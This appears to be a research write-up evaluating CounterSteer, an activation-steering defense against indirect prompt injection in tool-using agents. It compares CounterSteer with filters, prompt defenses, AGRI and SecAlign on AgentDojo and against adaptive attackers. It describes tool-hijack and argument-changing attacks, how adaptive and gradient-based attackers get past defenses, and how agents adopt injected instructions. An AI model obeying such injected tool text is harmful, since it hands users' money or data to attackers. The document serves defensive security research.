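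The attacks target agents, which are language models that complete tasks by calling tools such as an email reader or a payment service. An attacker can place an injection in the text a tool returns to make the agent call a tool the attacker chose (a tool hijack), or to change a detail, or argument, of a call the user wanted.

### Finding a direction that changes behavior

CounterSteer uses a steering vector computed as a difference of averages, but most of its five-step recipe consists of testing candidates:

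1. Build sets of episodes that differ only in chosen ways, such as the action an injection requests and whether the user authorized the agent to follow instructions in the document. Run the model, note which injections it follows, and record its features on the injected tokens.
2. At each layer, subtract the average features for resisted injections from the average for followed ones.
3. Rank the resulting directions. A good one comes out nearly the same when computed from separate parts of the data, and still distinguishes followed from resisted injections in a style left out of the fit.
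4. Subtract the direction during new attacks and check that the model follows fewer injections. Then add it and check that the model follows more.
5. Recompute the surviving direction from the full set, and search for layers and a strength that stop attacks while the model keeps doing its tasks.

The fourth step is necessary because a direction can predict what a model will do without causing it. One of Russinovich's candidates separated new attacks cleanly, yet steering along it barely changed their success rate (29.9% against 30.3%). On Qwen3-30B, steering along a direction that distinguishes the user's text from tool text had no effect. The same kind of direction affected attacks on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and the final vector includes a small share of it.

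Testing both addition and subtraction of the vector also helps rule out general damage to the model as the explanation. Subtracting any large vector might stop attacks by making the model worse at following all instructions, but that wouldn't explain why adding the vector makes it follow more injections. Adding it raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air. Adding it couldn't raise attack success on Gemma-4-31B, which already followed every injection.

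A separate study supports the distinction between predicting and causing. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) computed a direction that separates instructions from data. They then took pairs of prompts that needed different tools and swapped the part of their features that lies along this direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, swapping at layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, although a probe (a simple classifier trained on the features) could already distinguish instructions from data at those layers. Swapping at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs.

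Against 240 real injections in a simulated Slack workspace, subtracting that direction or a random one still left the attack success rate near the original 34.6%. Using a direction computed from episodes where the model was hijacked and episodes where it resisted, as in CounterSteer, cut the rate to 21.2%.

### Editing only what the tools return

CounterSteer edits the features while the model reads its input, and only at tokens that came from tools. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edit at each chosen layer is

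h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

α is the strength, and σ is the standard deviation of the fitting examples' features along d. The fraction scales the steered vector to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ restores the original length, so the edit changes only the feature vector's direction. For example, if h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and ασ is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5).

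On gpt-oss-20b, the edit acts at layers 12, 16 and 20 with a strength of about 8. It treats every tool token the same way, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. The edit skips the model's own words, but the edited features still affect them through attention.

Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that editing works better when it covers all the tool text. They tested a related edit, which subtracts only the part of the projection above its average on harmless prompts. When they applied it to a single token at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success was 84.1% in episodes that had reached at least a third step, compared with 25.0% at the first step. Over episodes of all lengths, attack success was 54.2% with the single-token edit and 32.3% when the edit covered the whole tool output.

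### Ten defenses on gpt-oss-20b

The main comparison uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Russinovich fixed a set of 180 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and ran ten defenses on them:

- Three defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions inside it, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. A prompt sandwich repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, and a reminder warns the model about injected instructions.
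- Three filters, PromptGuard-2, PIGuard and one built on the small language model DeBERTa, classify each tool message and remove those that look like attacks.
- A tool filter takes away most of the tools the agent could call.
- CachePrune, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CachePrune*, edits the cache, where a model stores features of earlier tokens for reuse. It estimates which of them make the model treat data as instructions, and removes those.
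- AGRI, from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, runs a probe on the features before each turn. If the probe detects an injection, AGRI starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting it, and does the same for the next three turns.

In the table, a case counts as compromised if the attacker's goal succeeds. The fourth column shows the share of user tasks that the agent completed during an attack. The last column shows results from a separate test with an adaptive attacker. All figures are percentages.

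| Defense | Compromised | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 100 | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Spotlighting | 42.0 | 92.5 | 61.6 | 58.5 |
| Prompt sandwich | 31.6 | 88.2 | 60.9 | 48.9 |
| Reminder | 27.3 | 88.7 | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| CachePrune | 21.6 | 88.7 | 68.8 | 30.5 |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5 | 100 | 31.1 | 52.7 |
| CounterSteer | 9.1 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 17.5 |
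| AGRI | 6.2 | 78.0 | – | 14.3 |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4 | 47.2 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| PIGuard | 1.1 | 58.2 | 10.6 | 16.6 |
| Tool filter | 0 | 10.9 | 10.6 | – |

The defenses with lower compromise rates than CounterSteer all keep much less benign utility. PIGuard deleted 56% of harmless tool messages, and the DeBERTa filter deleted 61%. PromptGuard-2 deleted none, so it kept all the benign utility, but during attacks it removed whole messages, including data the user needed. The agent then completed only 31.1% of tasks, compared with 71.6% under CounterSteer.

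Part of the filters' downside comes from deleting whole messages. Removing only the suspicious sentences would probably preserve more. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues) uses the model's attention to locate the injected tokens and cleans only those. *CausalArmor* (Le and Pfister, 2026) cleans a piece of retrieved text only if it influences a sensitive action more than the user's request does. The comparison included neither method, and either might do better than the three filters it tested.

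The model sometimes writes unusual spaces and dashes that AgentDojo's checkers mark as wrong, so Russinovich converted them to ordinary ones for every defense. CounterSteer kept 90.6% of benign utility with this conversion and 84.6% without it. The conversion is reasonable because these characters would rarely matter to a person reading the answer, though they might matter to software that reads it.

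In a separate main run on the same 180 cases, CounterSteer cut the compromise rate from 47.5% to 7.9% and kept 94.4% of benign utility. The main and comparison runs used the same settings, so the differences between them show how much results can vary. The comparison run is fairer for judging CounterSteer against the other defenses, but even there each defense has its own undefended baseline. AGRI's baseline was only 41.5%, so AGRI's lead over CounterSteer is smaller than the table suggests.

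In 36 of the 180 cases, the user's own request tells the agent to follow instructions in a retrieved document. All 14 compromises that remained in the main run came from these cases, while the prompt-level defenses left between 31 and 46 compromises in the other 144 cases. Russinovich considers such attacks outside CounterSteer's scope because the agent is doing what the user asked. This division was made after the failures were inspected, but it depends only on the user's request and applies equally to every defense. The overall rate is the more useful figure because a user whose money goes to an attacker is harmed whether or not they authorized the document.

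### Four other models

The table gives the main AgentDojo result for each of the five models.

| Model | Compromised, no defense | Compromised, CounterSteer | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The best defense varied by model. On GLM-4.5-Air, PIGuard stopped every attack but kept only 57.8% of benign utility. On Llama-3.1-8B, it protected clearly better than CounterSteer, with a compromise rate of 0.6%, and the loss of utility was modest, with 92.3% kept. Llama completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without a defense, so a filter that deletes useful messages had few successful tasks to disrupt.

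On Qwen3-30B, AGRI left 10.0% of cases compromised and kept all the benign utility. CounterSteer left 7.2% compromised, a difference of only five cases, so a defender who cared most about ordinary performance might well prefer AGRI on this test.

The effectiveness of prompt-level defenses also depends heavily on the model. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an instruction in the system prompt cut attack success from 34.6% to 3.4% on Qwen3.5-27B and from 6.9% to 0% on Gemma-4-31B, with no loss of ordinary performance. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell only from 47.2% to 38.8%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 19 models through 41,824 attacks, found that strengthening the instructions was the most effective single defense tested, though the effect on ordinary tasks varied. CounterSteer's large lead over prompts on gpt-oss-20b may therefore not hold on models that follow defensive instructions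 more reliably. *INFUSE* also found that safety classifiers built for chat did poorly on text hidden in an agent's environment.

### When the attacker adapts

The adaptive results in the first table come from the attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026), which rewrites each injection over six rounds in response to the defended agent's behavior. Against CounterSteer, it succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, about a quarter of the undefended rates. Its starting injections succeeded 14.7% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, so the rewriting added less than 3 points, though more rounds might add more.

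PromptGuard-2 and the prompt-level defenses gave much weaker protection. Attacks succeeded against PIGuard 16.6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, far above the 1.1% in the fixed test, and 36.0% of the time on Qwen3-30B. In AutoDojo's own experiments, filters were also less reliable than older tests had implied. Its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense, 28.0% with PIGuard and 33.4% with another filter, DataFilter. The best earlier attack had succeeded 5.7% of the time against DataFilter.

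AGRI had the lowest adaptive attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b, at 14.3%, but the rate against it on Qwen3-30B was 41.1%. Often the probe detected the injection and AGRI added its warning, but the model still followed the attacker, which Dong and colleagues call a knowledge-action gap. Their probes could detect exposure to injections in eight models, including one with 2.8 trillion parameters, and stayed accurate even on attacks that succeeded. CounterSteer changes the features directly, so it doesn't depend on the model acting on a warning as AGRI does.

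An attacker who had the exact steering vector and searched for attack texts using gradients through the defended gpt-oss-20b achieved a tool hijack in 2 of 52 samples. The same texts worked on the undefended model in 22 samples, fewer than the 26 for plain injections, so the search did not make the attacks stronger in general. Russinovich also replayed 2,052 attacks that had succeeded in a public red-teaming contest. CounterSteer stopped all of them, but they were written for other models, and only 128 worked on the undefended model.

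Fixed directions did worst against adaptive attackers on Llama-3.1-8B. CounterSteer cut AutoDojo's success rate only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Yu and colleagues tested their own direction against a different attack on the same model, and the attack succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. Because the two independent tests agree, CounterSteer's weak result is less likely to be an accident of one benchmark.

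### Steering compared with fine-tuning

*SecAlign* (2024) fine-tunes the model's weights to resist prompt injections. Each training example contains an injection, a response that answers the user and a response that obeys the injection, and the model learns to prefer the response that answers the user. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the method for agents.

Russinovich trained a SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b on 8,640 pairs, drawn from the same pool of samples used for CounterSteer's direction. On the 180 AgentDojo cases, the attacker succeeded 62 times without a defense, 32 times with CachePrune, 12 times with CounterSteer and 9 times with SecAlign. CounterSteer and SecAlign gave different results on only seven cases, five in SecAlign's favor, so the difference between them is not statistically significant. This older run allowed 768 tokens per turn instead of 4,096. The shorter limit cut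 off some attacks, so these counts aren't comparable with the percentages in the first table. With the longer limit, SecAlign kept 90.4% of the original model's benign utility, about the same as CounterSteer.

The two differed sharply when the attacker tried to change the arguments of legitimate calls. For each of 18 samples, the attacker tried 24 wordings against the live defended agent, and the sample counted as compromised if any wording worked.

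| Defense | Samples compromised | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success rate of each attempt, but that gives little protection against an attacker who can try 24 times. In SecAlign's single failure, the model quoted the injected text without adopting it. However, SecAlign was trained on the same families of wordings that the attacker searched, so the test doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Stronger attackers have broken fine-tuned defenses before, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks tailored to the model's architecture that break several of them.

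A stricter count includes only attempts that delivered the attacker's exact content. By that count, 1 sample failed with CounterSteer and none with SecAlign, but only 3 failed with no defense, so the looser count is more informative here.

### Why changed arguments get through

Russinovich's explanation is that the model accepts a changed argument only after reading the retrieved text, when CounterSteer no longer acts. A probe on the injected tokens ranked a followed injection above a resisted one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A probe at the point where the model wrote the argument did so 82% to 90% of the time.

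The transcripts fit this account. The model quotes the injected text in its own reasoning and then adopts it, typically writing the changed value about 1,300 characters into its reply. By then the instruction is part of the model's own text, which CounterSteer does not edit. SecAlign changes the weights that the model uses both to read and to write, which may be why it can stop these attacks.

Steering while the model writes made almost no difference. On a held-out set of 65 samples, 4 attacks succeeded with steering at both stages and 5 with the original defense. In the 24-wording search, the number of compromised samples fell only from 13 to 11. The features at that stage may reflect a decision the model has already made, in which case changing them would not change the decision. The probes were linear and covered only some positions, so they could have missed an earlier sign of the decision.

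Yu and colleagues got better results with arguments. In a test with six tools, their edit cut the use of malicious arguments from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on harmless arguments fell only from 92.5% to 91.2%. Their attacks were fixed in advance, and Qwen-2.5-7B usually writes a tool call without reasoning at length first, so an instruction has fewer chances to enter the model's own text. CounterSteer also did much better on fixed attacks of this type. On web pages, it cut their success rate from 96.2% to 13.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 80.8% to 1.9% on GLM-4.5-Air.

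### Fast queries, worse reasoning over retrieved text

CounterSteer had no measurable effect on speed. Reading the input took 0.181 seconds with steering and 0.182 without, and the model wrote 13.5 tokens per second either way. If a query involves no tools, the output is identical to the undefended model's.

The edit can hurt performance when a task depends on the steered text. Russinovich put standard test questions inside tool results and tested gpt-oss-20b with and without the edit. Accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at 91.2%, but accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, and the score for following instructions fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. The multiple-choice losses appeared only when the correct option wasn't listed first. In some cases, the model kept quoting the options until it ran out of tokens.

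Agents compare products, search results and contract terms, so an edit that makes a model worse at choosing among listed options could make them worse at this work. AgentDojo's task scores might not reveal the decline.

Much of the drop in harmless tasks completed seems to come from the size of the edit, whatever its direction. In an older run with the short token limit, CounterSteer lowered the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed by 14.5 points, while edits of the same size in two random directions lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3 points. The differences from CounterSteer could be chance, since only two random directions were tested. Even so, a more accurate direction probably wouldn't make the drop much smaller.

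Random directions gave less reliable protection. On one set of attacks, 2.6% succeeded with the fitted direction, compared with 19.1% with a matched random control. But on the data used for fitting, the success rate with random directions ranged from 0% to 47.7%, so a random direction can occasionally look like an excellent defense, and testing against only one would prove little.

Changing the edit's strength, α, is the main way to trade protection for performance. On Qwen3-30B, raising α from 12 to 14 cut the compromise rate from 9.4% to 3.3% but increased the loss on benign tasks from 5.4 to 19.6 points. On gpt-oss-20b, no tested strength gave clear protection while keeping more than 95% of benign utility.

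### Rivals rebuilt by a competitor

Russinovich, who developed CounterSteer, ran the comparison and had to rebuild several of the competing defenses, including CachePrune, which had no public code. The rebuilt CachePrune cut attack success from 51% to 1% in a setting modeled on the original experiments, which suggests that it works as intended, although the attack texts approximated the originals.

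AGRI's public release contained only the probes, so Russinovich wrote the rest from the published description. The rebuilt version protected gpt-oss-20b about as well as the original, which had cut attack success from 44.0% to 7.0% in tests by Dong and colleagues. However, AGRI kept 78.0% of benign utility in Russinovich's test, compared with about 95% in the developers' own. Much of this gap comes from the undefended model, which completed about 91% of tasks in Russinovich's setup and 70.6% in the developers'. The defended models completed similar shares, 70.9% and 66.8%. It isn't clear which setup better represents how much AGRI reduces ordinary performance.

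Russinovich did not compare CounterSteer with three similar defenses, V-Steer, ICON and ARGUS. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes V-Steer, which rescales cached features according to labels that mark which parts of the text have priority. Like CounterSteer, V-Steer needs no training and no detector. ICON and ARGUS edit a model's internals when a probe detects an attack. No independent replication of CounterSteer appears to have been published, so the work by Yu and colleagues is the nearest outside check.

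### A new direction for every model

CounterSteer needs access to the model's internals and a separate fit for each model. It gives no protection when a user pastes in text from a poisoned web page. Recording the features and computing a direction took about one to two hours on the models with clean records. Testing took longer. The full procedure for Llama-3.1-8B took 8.6 hours, and the AgentDojo run alone took 12.2 hours for GLM-4.5-Air.

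The finished vectors for gpt-oss-20b take up about 15 kilobytes, but finding them involved testing at least 16 directions, 16 strengths and 20 variants of the method. With so many trials, a configuration can look best by chance. One variant halved the success rate of argument attacks on the development samples, from 12.6% to 6.3%. On held-out samples, the attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against that variant and 4.2% against the existing version, so Russinovich rejected the variant.

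A defender may also need different directions for different sources of text. Yu and colleagues found that a direction fitted to one set of tool outputs cut attack success there from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. A direction fitted to memory attacks cut their success rate from 62.4% to 18.5% and had little effect elsewhere. CounterSteer used one set of vectors per model across all of AgentDojo's settings, with better results. The difference could come from its more varied fitting examples or from its edit, which covers every tool token at several layers. However, neither study tested CounterSteer on an agent's memory.
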